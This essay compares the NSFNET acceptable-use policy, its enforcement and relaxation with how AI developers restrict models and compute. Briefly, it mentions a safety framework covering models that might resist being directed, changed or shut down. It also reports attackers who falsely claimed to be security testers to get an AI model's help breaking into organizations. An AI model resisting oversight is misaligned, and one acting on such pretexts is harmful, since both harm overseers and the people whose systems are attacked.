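# The NSFNET acceptable-use policy and the lifting of restrictions on AI models and computing power

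## NSFNET and restricted AI access in outline

The National Science Foundation Network (NSFNET) was a computer network that linked American universities and research centers from the mid-1980s to 1995. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds research and education in science, sponsored it. The NSF's written acceptable-use policy (AUP) limited traffic on the backbone, the network's long-distance trunk, to research and education. The agency relaxed the policy in steps, and it lapsed on 30 April 1995, when the NSF retired the backbone and commercial carriers took over.

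AI companies and governments now withhold some AI models, and the chips that run them, from most people who want to use them. Sometimes they admit a small group first and widen access after a trial. NSFNET is a completed case for comparison. It went from a restricted network to an open one within about ten years, and the people who ran it left detailed records.

### The three tiers of NSFNET

At the lowest tier, each university ran a campus network that connected its computers. A regional network, also called a mid-level network, connected the campuses in one area. The backbone connected the regional networks to one another and to the NSF-funded supercomputer centers. A chemist in Houston who wanted to use the supercomputer in San Diego would send data over the campus network to SESQUINET, the regional network in Texas. SESQUINET passed the data to the backbone, which carried it to California.

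All this depended on TCP/IP, a set of shared rules that lets computers of different makes exchange data in small packets. According to *NSFNET*, the project's final report, the NSF required TCP/IP when it invited bids for a larger backbone in June 1987, partly because no company owned the standard.

The AUP applied only to the backbone, and the regional networks could write their own usage guidelines. Stephen Wolff, who directed the NSF's networking division, recalled that the agency chose to manage the backbone itself and "let the regionals connect everybody else".

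### Who ran the backbone and who paid for it

The first backbone opened in 1986 and linked six sites at 56 kilobits per second (kbit/s), about the speed of a home modem in the late 1990s. It was overloaded by mid-1987, and in November the NSF chose Merit Network, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Merit designed, managed and operated the new backbone. IBM supplied the switching computers and their software, and MCI supplied the circuits at reduced rates.

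Merit worked under a cooperative agreement, a type of federal award that, unlike an ordinary grant, lets the agency take a substantial part in guiding the project. IBM joined because its large machines performed poorly on the TCP/IP networks that most campuses had adopted, and MCI, known in the industry as a voice company, joined to learn the data business. In September 1990 the partners announced a nonprofit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), which from then on ran the backbone as Merit's subcontractor.

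The NSF paid for only part of the NSFNET backbone. Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, put the backbone's cost at about $10 million a year, of which the NSF gave less than $3 million. The State of Michigan gave $1 million, and IBM and MCI covered the rest with contributed services. The NSF spent $57.9 million over the seven and a half years of the agreement. That averages well over twice the 1990 rate, so the faster backbone of the 1990s evidently cost the agency much more.

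The NSF also paid only part of the operating costs of the regional networks it funded, roughly 40 percent. Membership fees, state governments and donations in kind covered the rest. Campuses probably spent seven to ten times as much each year as the regional networks and the backbone together, and no federal program helped them, though Kahin warned that these figures were very rough estimates.

The NSF therefore set the terms for a system that others had mostly paid for. It could do so because the backbone was the common path between regions and the agency let regional networks use it for free. UUNET and PSI, two young providers that sold internet connections, also paid nothing, as long as the traffic they sent across it supported research and education.

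Demand grew faster than anyone had planned for. The 1988 backbone ran at 1.5 megabits per second (Mbit/s), and by 1989 its traffic was doubling every seven months. The next backbone ran at 45 Mbit/s, enough to carry some 1,400 pages of single-spaced text every second. It was about 800 times as fast as the original backbone, which the 1988 one had replaced. The number of connected networks rose from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995, when over two-fifths of them were outside the United States.

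The main dates are these:

- **1985:** The NSF starts the NSFNET program and begins funding five supercomputer centers.
- **1986:** The first backbone opens, with six sites at 56 kbit/s.
- **July 1988:** Merit, IBM and MCI open the 1.5 Mbit/s backbone, with 13 sites.
- **Summer 1989:** MCI Mail, a commercial email service, connects to NSFNET as an experiment.
- **November 1991:** The partners complete the 45 Mbit/s backbone, with 16 sites.
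- **October 1992:** Congress lets the NSF support networks that also carry substantial commercial traffic.
- **30 April 1995:** The NSF retires the backbone.

### Commercialization and privatization

Wolff separated the opening of NSFNET into two changes at a Harvard workshop in March 1990, and Kahin recorded the definitions. Commercialization meant letting commercial users and providers onto the network, while privatization meant ending the federal government's role in providing or subsidizing it.

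Either can happen without the other. A government can keep paying for a network that any business may use, as it does for roads, or stop paying for one whose new owners still admit only universities. NSFNET in 1990 was a mixture. Private companies owned the physical circuits, corporate laboratories belonged to regional networks (some had voting rights), and a paid news service and a parts broker were already doing business over the internet. But every use of the backbone still had, in principle, to support research or education.

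Wolff thought privatization might settle the argument about commercial use. The NSF could subsidize the backbone's users instead of the backbone itself, and they would then buy service from whichever company they liked. Once private companies were selling backbone service in a real market, it would matter much less what traffic a subsidized backbone could properly carry. The free backbone hindered such a market because it took customers that private providers needed.

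Kahin also gave a reason for the opposite order. Weak regional networks might not survive the loss of their subsidies unless they could first attract commercial services and enough paying members, so "commercialization may need to precede privatization". Events roughly followed that order. Commercial email began as a trial in 1989. From 1991 a subsidiary of ANS could sell commercial service over the same lines that carried the NSF's traffic, and businesses shared those lines with the federally funded service for about four years, until the government's backbone shut down in 1995.

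The commercialization of NSFNET, which concerned who could use the network and for what, is more relevant to AI models than its privatization. Private companies build and own the leading models and sell access to them from the start, so there is seldom a public operator who could withdraw. Privatization has a closer counterpart in publicly funded computing for researchers.

### How developers restrict a model

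A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training to make the model perform well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer who wants to restrict access must therefore control both who holds the weights and who may send requests to the machines that hold them.

The most restrictive arrangement is to keep the model internal. Only the developer's own staff and software use it, perhaps to write code or help build the next model, and outsiders may not know it exists. This restricts the public far more than the company, which can still get most of the benefit.

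Under trusted access, the developer opens a model to a limited set of vetted users, such as security researchers, government testers or selected customers. They may get the model earlier than everyone else, or get functions that the developer blocks for ordinary users. The weights normally stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can end a user's access by closing the account. Developers vet users mainly on who they are, whereas the NSF restricted traffic mainly by its purpose, whoever sent it.

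API access opens the model to a much wider public. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The customer's request travels over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. Consumer chatbots work in much the same way. Because every request passes through its machines, the developer can cap the number of requests, exclude whole countries, refuse certain subjects, keep logs and cut off a customer who breaks the terms. It can also tighten these limits later, even after a long period of open sale. Of all the forms of AI access, this one most resembles the NSFNET backbone, where an operator kept control of the facility and let others use it on conditions.

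With open weights, the developer gives up that control. People can download the parameters, run the model on their own computers, retrain it for new tasks and remove its safeguards. A license may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot enforce it by cutting off access. Because the developer also cannot recall the copies, a mistake in releasing weights is irreversible, unlike most mistakes in API access.

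Developers often move through several of these arrangements with the same model. Staged release means opening a model to successively larger groups, such as staff, then vetted testers, then paying customers. Developers do not have to complete the sequence, and many models never go beyond an API.

### Restricting a model and restricting compute

Compute is the processing power, mainly specialized chips in data centers, that developers need to train and run models. Governments can restrict it by requiring a license to export the chips, and cloud companies can restrict it by turning customers away. These controls differ from controls on a model because a model's weights are information, which can be copied at very little cost without taking anything from the original holder. Chips are physical objects that are expensive to make and that inspectors can count, and when one user takes an hour of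 computing, nobody else can use it.

The two restrictions also differ in scope. If a developer withholds a model, users can turn to a rival's, but a shortage of compute limits everything they might train or run, whichever company made the model.

In practice people need both. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open, downloadable weights are "inert" on their own, and that only a small elite has the money, computing power and engineering skill to use them. A model can therefore be free of legal restrictions while most people still depend on someone else's computers to use it.

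Price can also exclude people where no rule does. According to the US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI isn't having a ’90s internet moment* (Bochev, 2025), buyers of large-scale compute must often sign long-term contracts that most academics and many startups cannot afford. NSFNET had the reverse problem, because its capacity was scarce but free to use. The NSF worried in 1990 that congestion would return and drive users away, as it had before the 1988 upgrade. The backbone's capacity could run out, as compute can, and its operator attached conditions to its use, as an API's operator does.

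### Earlier comparisons

The most direct link between NSFNET and AI is the NSF itself. Since January 2024 it has run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power and data with the help of companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations center for NAIRR, which it calls the program's "operational backbone". GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center is one of the two institutions that will lead it. The same center was one of the six sites on the first NSFNET backbone in 1986. However, NAIRR supplies compute to researchers, so it offers little guidance on when to lift a restriction on a model.

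Others have used the early internet to argue for a particular policy. Bochev holds that TCP/IP made the internet open to all, and wants common standards and an open exchange to do the same for compute. Bochev runs such an exchange and so has a stake in this policy. The argument does not mention NSFNET, although the NSF's insistence on TCP/IP in 1987 is a good example of a public funder promoting an open standard. The blogger peteridah, in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, likens the dispute over open weights to the change of platforms that produced the modern internet. An open letter of July 2026 prompted the post. In the letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely.

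Writers on the cost of AI infrastructure more often cite older precedents. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar observes that people bring up railroads, electricity and telecommunications mostly to argue about whether a crash is coming. Kshirsagar adds that investors lost money in those booms but society kept useful infrastructure, which may not happen with AI. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* discusses the land grants and loans that built the transcontinental railroad, and considers what the public should get in return for such help. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) cite past American public support for space and telecommunications to argue for public ownership.

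These arguments concern money, standards and ownership. Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, comes closer to the question of who may use a model, asking whether access to AI is changing from a privilege into a right, as access to other technologies did once people needed them to take a full part in society. Nobody seems to have used the NSF's acceptable-use policy, and the steps the agency took to relax it, as a guide to API access, so what follows is a first test of that comparison.

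## What the use restrictions were meant to protect

The NSFNET backbone had an acceptable-use policy from its first year. In *Re: CIX connectivity*, Wolff (1993) dated the policy to 1986 and suspected that the ARPANET, the Defense Department's older research network, had one too, though he had never seen it written down. Until mid-1990 the NSF required that use of the backbone support "scientific research and other scholarly activities", a phrase that left most practical questions open. In the June 1992 version of the policy, the agency answered many of them in eleven numbered clauses (NSF, 1992).

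### The eleven clauses

Clause 1 states the general principle that the backbone exists "to support open research and education in and among US research and instructional institutions". The clause also allows use by the research arms of for-profit firms, but only when they engage in open scholarly communication and research. Use for any other purpose is unacceptable. A drug company's laboratory could therefore exchange drafts with a university co-author, but the company could not send trade secrets between its plants.

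Clauses 2 to 9 list uses that the NSF specifically accepted. Clause 2 covers communication with foreign researchers and educators, provided that the networks they use give Americans access in return. Clauses 3 and 4 cover professional activities, such as keeping up with a field, debating its issues, and working for learned societies, government advisory bodies and standards committees. Clause 5 allows applying for and administering research grants and contracts, but not other fundraising or public relations. Clause 6 adds any other administration that directly supports research and instruction.

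Clause 7 let companies announce new products and services that researchers or teachers could use, but it ruled out "advertising of any kind". A software firm could tell laboratories that a new version was out, but it could not urge them to buy it. Announcements and advertising can be hard to tell apart in practice. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), a history of the period, Wolff had interpreted even the older, stricter wording liberally enough to let a data-processing company regularly post news of its releases to a mailing list.

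Clause 8 allows traffic from other federal agencies' networks if it meets those agencies' own policies, so the NSF did not have to judge it again. Clause 9 allows communication incidental to an acceptable use, such as two physicists arranging dinner while discussing an experiment, unless it is illegal or specifically unacceptable.

The last two clauses list the unacceptable uses. Clause 10 bars for-profit activities that no earlier clause covers. *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks* (Partan, 1992), a mailing-list post, reproduces the February 1992 version, which gave examples: consulting for pay, running a campus store and selling tickets to sports events. That version also barred use "by for-profit institutions" unless another clause covered it. The June text dropped the examples and the reference to institutions, so clause 10 depends only on the activity. Clause 11 bars "extensive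 use for private or personal business", so a little such use is allowed.

A closing note gives the NSF's networking division the power to settle any question about what the policy means.

### Lexis for law schools but not for Apple

Lexis, a database of court decisions and statutes that lawyers pay to search, is an example of how the rule worked. According to Wolff (1991), in *Forwarded from PACS-L Digest*, only law schools could reach Lexis over the internet, under an agreement between the NSF and JvNCnet, a regional network based in New Jersey.

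Suppose a law student searches Lexis for cases on software copyright. Lexis is a business and charges for the search, but the search serves education, so clause 1 covers it and the ban on for-profit activity in clause 10 does not apply. If a lawyer in Apple's legal department runs the same search to prepare for a lawsuit, it is not allowed on the backbone, because the legal department is not a research arm, a lawsuit is not open scholarship, and no other clause covers the search.

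The seller, the database and the words of the query are the same in both cases, and only the purpose differs. *Toward a Public Metanetwork* (Kahin and McConnell, 1992) states the principle: "The nature of the use is determinative, not the status of the user." Apple's status as a company is therefore not decisive. An engineer in an Apple research laboratory could have used the backbone to write a paper with a professor, but a professor who searched Lexis as a paid consultant would have broken the rule.

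### Why the NSF limited its own network

The NSF defended the policy mainly on legal grounds. When network operators complained in December 1991, Wolff (1991) replied in *Re: The WEIS/AUPPERLE letter* that federal agencies may spend taxpayers' money only on purposes consistent with their mission or the legislation behind it. Because the penalties for misuse were severe, he thought agencies could be forgiven for erring on the side of caution. A month later, in *Scriptural Texts for Acceptable Use*, Wolff (1992) promised a new policy that would give the NSF's founding legislation "the most liberal possible interpretation".

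That policy came out in February 1992. At a House hearing on 12 March, Rick Boucher, who chaired the science subcommittee, questioned whether the law required a use policy at all. Kahin and McConnell report that the NSF pointed to a section of its 1950 act that directs it to support computing "primarily for research and education in the sciences and engineering". It then conceded that the policy "may be more restrictive than is legally required". Because "primarily" leaves room for other uses, the act permitted the restriction more clearly than it required it. Four days after the hearing, Wolff (1992), in *Re: Books and journals on-line from publishers and vendors*, admitted that he had come without the specific citations, and that the policy might fall if Congress read the law differently.

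The NSF also wanted to be fair to unsubsidized carriers such as SprintNet and Tymnet, which ran public data networks and charged customers for connection time. Kahin recorded the concern that a free backbone carrying commercial services would compete unfairly with these carriers. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, Wolff held that the government should create the first demand for networking and then get out of the way of viable businesses. An analysis by btw.media suggests that the policy may even have helped private carriers, because businesses that could not use the backbone had to buy service elsewhere.

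By 1992, however, some private carriers wanted the rule removed. Mitchell Kapor, who chaired an association of commercial internet providers, and William Schrader, the president of PSI, told Boucher's subcommittee that the policy gave ANS a monopoly over commercial traffic between backbone sites. Both had an interest in repeal, since PSI and the association's other members competed with ANS. Still, their opposition makes it hard to defend the rule as protection for private carriers.

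Congestion was the practical concern. In 1990 traffic was growing by 15 to 20 percent a month or more, and the number of campus connections had tripled in a year. Banning particular uses could do little against such growth. Kahin reports that Wolff suggested moving email and news, about 30 percent of the traffic, from the subsidized backbone to private providers. At 20 percent monthly growth, traffic would have returned to its old level in about two months (0.70 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.01). Restricting commercial information services would have helped even less, because they hardly used the network yet. The NSF relieved congestion by installing faster lines.

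None of these reasons was that the traffic was dangerous. The policy mentions illegal use once, as a limit on incidental communication, and the one-line section on security in Kahin's report states only that the report does not discuss it. People did know that a network could spread harm. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Internet worm, disabled thousands of computers. Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, then asked the NSF whether it could send fixes to its customers over the internet. Wolff (1991), in *one commercial site's interpretation of NSFNET restrictions*, recalled this as a sensible request, to which "of course NSF said 'yes'". The agency responded to that emergency by allowing more commercial traffic.

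### Why AI companies restrict models

AI companies explain their restrictions in two kinds of document. Usage policies list what customers may not do. Safety frameworks describe how a company tests a model for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will add if it finds them.

The companies write most about misuse. Under its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI tracks whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could speed up the development of AI itself. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm counts as "High" risk, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

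Anthropic applied its own framework when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met this threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it added stricter protections against misuse and theft of the weights. Under this approach, the company can impose a restriction because of doubt alone but needs evidence of safety to lift it.

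A model can also cause harm even when nobody intends it. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them, change them or shut them down. Vetting customers helps little, because a well-meaning customer can trigger this behavior. The company has to test the model further or limit what it can access and do.

Another reason to restrict use is limited capacity, which is the closest to the NSF's own reason. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers after a small number of them had kept its coding tool running around the clock. These subscribers used a great deal of computing power for a flat fee, much as networks used the NSFNET backbone for free, but nobody suggested that their programs were harmful. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

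Companies also have commercial reasons for restricting their models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and keeping weights private protects the product a company sells. Commercial reasons are hard to separate from the others, since a restriction adopted for safety may also hold back a company's rivals. The NSF earned nothing from the backbone, so its motives were easier to judge, although IBM and MCI hoped to profit from the work eventually.

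National security concerns lead companies to consider who the customer is. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving firms that are more than half owned by companies from countries where it does not sell, such as China, even if the firm is based elsewhere. It argued that such firms could be made to share data or to help their governments' armed forces and intelligence services. Unlike the NSF's rule, this restriction prevents these firms from using the model even for open research. The US government also added limits on new models in 2026.

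### What would remove each reason

A lifting condition is a change that would remove the reason for a restriction. For each reason, the table lists a lifting condition and who could check whether it has been met.

| Reason for the restriction | Lifting condition | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| NSFNET: legal mission | A law or executive order permits wider use | Anyone who reads it; the courts in a dispute |
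| NSFNET: fairness to other carriers | Commercial users pay their share, or the subsidy ends | Rival carriers and federal auditors |
| NSFNET: congestion | Capacity stays ahead of demand | Anyone who reads Merit's traffic statistics |
| AI: misuse | Safeguards withstand determined attackers, or defenders have fixed the weaknesses an attacker would use | The developer, and outside testers with enough access |
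| AI: unreliable behavior | Tests reliably predict how the model behaves in real use | Nobody fully, with present methods |
| AI: scarce capacity | The developer has enough computing power for everyone who will pay | The developer; customers see only prices and limits |
| AI: commercial interest | Wider access earns more than withholding it | The developer |
| AI: national security | Access would no longer give a hostile state an important advantage | Governments, partly from secret evidence |

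Wolff wrote in December 1991 that settling the matter for NSFNET would take either much better "policy-based routing", meaning equipment that could direct traffic according to rules about its use, or a White House order relaxing the restrictions. Congress changed the law in 1992 to allow additional uses that would "tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" to support research and education. The new test was easier to apply because the NSF could judge whether commercial customers were helping to pay for a bigger and better network, whereas nobody could see the purpose behind each message.

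A 1990 Senate bill, S. 1067, had proposed a more ambitious test. It provided for a National Research and Education Network (NREN), a faster successor to NSFNET. The version marked up in April 1990, which Kahin reproduces, required that the new network be "phased out when commercial networks can meet the networking needs of American researchers". This was a condition for ending a government network, not for relaxing the rules on its use, but those rules would have ended with the network.

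The test had two advantages. Researchers, whose needs were what mattered, could say whether commercial service was good enough, and the companies that wanted their business had a strong incentive to prove that it was. The decision would not have had to depend on the NSF's opinion of its own usefulness.

The bill's test was weak because the word "needs" was vague. Commercial providers were going first to cities with many laboratories, such as Boston and San Francisco, where connections were cheap to build. A physicist in Boston might have had several suppliers to choose from while a college in a remote state had none, and the bill did not make clear whether both had to be served to meet the test. Needs could also grow as technology improved, and commercial networks might then never meet them.

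People at the NSF drew different conclusions about how soon the government's role could end. In April 1991 a correspondent asked why anyone would need NSFNET if every regional network joined a commercial exchange. Wolff (1991), in *Re: ANS Acceptable Use Policy*, answered "WE WOULDN'T" and added that the government's effort to build a market seemed to have worked. Eleven months later Nico Habermann, the NSF official responsible for computing, gave Boucher's subcommittee reasons to stay involved, including research on networks a hundred times as capable, equal access for isolated regions, and links to schools (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992, *Management of NSF Network*). These positions are compatible, because private companies could take over ordinary service while the government went on funding experiments and remote campuses. It therefore matters which service a phase-out test covers.

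Congress dropped the phrase from the list of network characteristics in the High Performance Computing Act of 1991. The list instead directs agencies to buy standard commercial services "whenever feasible". This instruction is looser, but agencies could follow it one purchase at a time without first deciding that the whole market was ready.

The AI conditions are harder to verify, mainly because the developer usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and makes the decision. Outsiders can check a claim about safeguards only by attacking the model themselves, which generally requires the developer's permission. Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026 partly addresses this problem by providing for regular public risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. But no group of users has the role that researchers had under S. 1067. Customers can tell whether a model is useful to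 them, but not whether it would help someone else make a weapon.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to confirming first that the risks have really changed, acknowledging the change publicly, and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Commercial alternatives also weakened the case for the NSF's policy. Once businesses could buy equivalent service elsewhere, they no longer needed the subsidized network for their traffic, so the problem shrank. By contrast, a rival's release of a dangerous model reduces only the benefit of one company's restraint, while the danger remains or grows.

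### Comparing a rule about purpose with a rule about hazard

These differences support a serious objection to the whole comparison. The NSF considered commercial traffic harmless and objected only to making taxpayers pay for it. If Apple's lawyers had run a prohibited search over the backbone, the public would have lost a tiny amount of subsidized capacity, and the NSF could have stopped them the next day. An AI company that wrongly gives an attacker access to a dangerous model may contribute to injuries that nobody can undo. On this view, NSFNET was easy to open because nothing terrible could follow, and its history is no guide to when to release a model that might help build a weapon.

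The objection is right about the harm mistakes can do, and for the gravest hazards it is decisive. But it doesn't account for how companies apply their restrictions. Many of the abilities that worry them have both good and bad uses, so a rule against a hazard becomes a rule about purpose. A security expert has to find a flaw in a computer system before repairing it, and an attacker also starts by finding one. Anthropic's usage policy, revised in 2025, forbids breaking into networks but supports searching for weaknesses with the system owner's consent. Two people can therefore send identical requests of which only one is acceptable, which gives the developer the same problem that the NSF had with Lexis.

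A computer also cannot tell the purpose of a request from the request itself. In his message of December 1991, Wolff agreed with a correspondent that nobody could declare information commercial without knowing how the recipient would use it. The best available substitute was to label an entire network as commercial or as conforming to the policy, an approximation he called "terrible". AI companies also rely on labels. In February 2026, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives people who verify their identity fuller use of its models for defensive security work. Identity is easier to check than purpose, but it is an imperfect guide to purpose because a verified expert may still misuse the model and an honest newcomer may have no credentials.

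People can also lie about their purpose. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into organizations. The attackers told the model they worked for a security company and were testing defenses. On NSFNET, a similar lie would have let someone use the network without paying for it, whereas this one helped attackers get into other people's systems. An AI company therefore has reason to demand more proof of purpose than the NSF did, though proof is just as hard to get.

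Some restrictions on AI models have nothing to do with hazards. A weekly limit on heavy users addresses congestion, which also worried the NSF, and a company could likewise lift it once supply has caught up with demand. Restrictions are harder to assess when a company gives several reasons for one of them. More chips would remove the need to ration a model but would not make it less useful to an attacker, so if the company cites only "safety", outsiders can't tell which condition must be met before the restriction is lifted. The NSF also had mixed reasons, but it stated them separately enough for Boucher to challenge the legal one on its own.

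## Enforcement and unrestricted alternatives

The acceptable-use policy defined what people could send over the backbone but included no method of enforcement. Users were supposed to police themselves, regional networks wrote it into their customers' contracts, and Merit and ANS decided which networks' traffic the backbone would carry.

### Promises and contracts

The policy relied on most users to keep a promise to follow it. In *your mail*, a message to a list for network operators, Poole (1994) wrote that compliance had rested on "an honor system up to now". A company that wanted a connection usually bought it from a regional network, whose standard contract required customers to follow the NSF's policy. In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, Curran (2015), who helped connect customers in those years, recalled that providers also asked each applicant what research or educational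 purpose the connection would serve.

Providers stopped questioning new customers in about 1991. Curran traced the change to the interim policy of June 1990, which required use to support "research and education in and among academic institutions". The new wording differed little from the old, but providers thought it was enough to let them sign up customers without asking.

Because regional networks set their own policies, one message could cross several networks with different rules. Richard Mandelbaum (1991) advised a colleague that the strictest policy along the path applied. Someone at New York University might write to a company over three networks that avoided the backbone, and the company's reply might cross the backbone. The message and the reply would then fall under different rules, although neither person had chosen the route.

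A business unsure whether its use was allowed could ask the NSF. According to Kahin and McConnell, the agency almost always approved commercial uses that supported research and education, but only on an "experimental basis". A publisher planning to sell journals over the network for years could not rely much on such permission.

### Filtering by network number

The only automatic check was on whole networks. Each network had a number, and its owner chose one or more regional networks to represent it. Merit recorded the choice in a database. As btw.media explains, when a regional network announced that it could deliver traffic to that number, the backbone's equipment ignored the announcement if it did not match the database.

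Engineers had designed this check to stop one regional network from claiming another's destinations. It also let the operators exclude networks whose owners had not accepted the AUP. An engineer who signed as drc (1994) wrote that Merit and ANS were filtering by network number to meet the NSF's requirement.

Inbar (2015), writing in the same discussion as Curran, recalled trying to chat from Brandeis University, near Boston, with friends who had accounts at the World, a local company that sold dial-up internet access. They could not open a direct chat, which the World's owners blamed on routing restrictions on commercial networks. They could still talk through a chat system whose servers relayed messages to one another, and email also got through. Kahin and McConnell noted that mail traveled freely whatever its origin, while companies like the World could not offer file transfer or remote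 login across the backbone.

The filter therefore enforced the rule poorly. It could stop a student from discussing coursework with a friend who had a commercial account but let a salesperson's email through.

A company that declared itself commercial could also lose access to most internet users. Dialog, which sold searches of research databases, would not guarantee that all its traffic complied with the policy. Wolff explained in December 1991 that Dialog, a customer of ANS, had apparently had to declare itself "commercial" instead. Schrader of PSI described the result in the testimony that Habermann and colleagues gave to Boucher's subcommittee in March 1992. He said that few regional networks had signed the contracts needed to accept ANS's commercial traffic, so Dialog could reach fewer than 5 percent of internet users. Dialog then agreed to carry only research and education traffic.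 Schrader competed with ANS and told the story to discredit it, but it still shows a clear incentive for sellers to promise compliance rather than admit to other business, since the promise let them reach nearly all users.

Operators also disagreed about who should do the filtering. One notice warned regional networks that 94 newly connected networks might send traffic that broke the AUP, and advised them to inform their users or set up their own filters. Passwaters, who worked in operations at SURAnet, the regional network for the southeastern states, asked why the regional networks should have to adjust to an arrangement that benefited commercial carriers.

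Growth eventually made the method impractical. Merit's database held 8,997 configured networks in January 1993. *Additions to the NSFNET policy-based routing database* (Enke, 1994) lists 29,972 by May 1994, more than three times as many. Routing equipment was running short of room for so many entries, so engineers wanted to combine neighboring network numbers into blocks and list each block once. But a block might include both customers who had accepted the AUP and customers who had not, and the backbone could then no longer admit only those who had accepted it.

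In April 1994 Wolff asked network operators whether the NSF should waive the AUP solely to make this change. *Waiving the AUP for CIDRization* (Mohta, 1994) quotes the request, including the NSF lawyers' worry that customers would cancel their commercial contracts, move to the free backbone and bankrupt the private providers. Mohta, the director of engineering at the California network CERFnet, welcomed the waiver anyway. Poole thought it unnecessary, because providers could agree to tell their customers about the rule. MM (1994) suggested keeping the rule but no longer using routing to enforce it. Some network operators were by then ready to go back to an honor system.

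### Violations nobody counted

Kapor told the 1992 hearing that people could use email for business "with impunity because e-mail is private". Neither he nor any other witness said how many people did.

Merit's traffic statistics could not have shown whether traffic complied with the acceptable-use policy, because they sorted it by the type of program that sent it. In March 1992, file transfers made up about half the data on the older of the two backbones then running, and email about 7 percent. A fifth of the packets came from programs that were not on Merit's list. Even when the program was identified, the statistics did not distinguish a research file, such as a star catalog, from a commercial one, such as a price list.

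The other evidence is anecdotal. Grudin (2015) recalled visiting a computing institute at the University of Southern California in 1993 and remarking that commercial traffic seemed to have begun. The staff replied emphatically that this was because enforcement was lax.

*NSF AUP restrictions* (Poulsen, 1994) gives the clearest account of how the rule affected an honest customer. Poulsen worked in Denmark for a maker of network equipment, and the AUP addendum to his internet contract made him responsible for keeping unacceptable traffic off the backbone. He wanted to exchange business letters with a Canadian manufacturer, which he was fairly sure the policy did not allow. If he signed the addendum, his letters would cross the backbone and break the rule, but if he refused, a filter would block them. He wrote that other customers signed and then blamed their providers if traffic took the wrong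 path, but that doing the same "would be cheating!!"

Poulsen had found a basic weakness in the filter. It relied on signed promises, so it excluded people who admitted they would break the rule but let in those who kept quiet. He thought the NSF could enforce the policy properly by dropping all traffic between two commercial sites, even when both had signed, which would have pushed companies onto other networks very quickly. As alternatives, he suggested shutting down the backbone within months or giving up the policy.

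Some companies stayed off the network instead. Kapor testified that nobody agreed in practice on how to apply the AUP, and that publishers and database companies would not offer services until they could be sure they were not violating it. He named none of them, and he chaired an association whose members sold unrestricted service. But Kahin had also found in 1990 that companies made remarkably little use of the networks to sell information. He attributed this partly to regional networks' unease about usage policies, but also to sellers who did not know about the opportunity or feared losing control of their products.

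Many businesses were on the internet despite the policy. By Kapor's own figures, commercial organizations accounted for nearly 60 percent of registered computing sites in 1992. Many had joined for research or had bought service from a provider without restrictions. Uncertainty about the policy did the most harm to anyone who wanted to sell to university users, because those customers were on restricted networks. Eric Hood, who spoke for the regional networks, compared the arrangement to having two telephones on every desk, one for educational calls and one for commercial calls.

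### The networks without a use policy

A company that wanted to write to professors and also do business needed a second path for its business traffic. Three providers sold one: PSI, through its network PSINet; UUNET, through Alternet; and CERFnet, run by the company General Atomics. All three had nonprofit roots. PSI was a spinoff of New York's regional network, UUNET began as a nonprofit corporation, and CERFnet received NSF money at the start.

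The AUP helped shape what providers sold. A provider could use the backbone for free, but not to connect its own paying customers to one another, as Wolff told the hearing. PSI therefore leased long-distance circuits and ran a national network at 1.5 Mbit/s. Its customers reached universities through the NSF's backbone and everything else through PSI's. Kahin and McConnell credit this combination with attracting companies that knew the internet from academic work but also wanted it for private research or other business. By March 1992 PSI served 1,500 organizations and 3,000 individuals.

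If a customer of PSI wanted to do business with a customer of Alternet, the two networks needed a connection that bypassed the NSF's backbone. In 1991 the three providers formed the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX, pronounced "kicks"). They installed shared equipment in the San Francisco Bay Area, where each could hand traffic directly to the others. They copied the idea from two exchanges that federal agencies used to connect their own networks.

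The CIX did not restrict the type of traffic. Members each paid the same fixed fee and did not bill one another for the data they exchanged, so nobody had to measure it or ask what it was for. Any commercial carrier could join. By March 1992 there were seven members, including Sprint and two European providers, and their customers could reach more than 3,000 companies without using the NSFNET backbone. ANS stayed out at first because of a dispute over payment.

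The exchange did not immediately give customers a complete alternative to the NSF's backbone. Poulsen complained in 1994 that large CIX members still sent traffic to the backbone by default when they had no better route. When his provider's link to the United States failed for a while, he could not reach most American sites over the fallback route. Crepin-Leblond (2015), a participant in the later discussion, nevertheless called the CIX a key catalyst for changes in use policies. The same message quotes Curran, who recalled that the NSF's backbone generally did not carry traffic for commercial networks that stayed outside the CIX.

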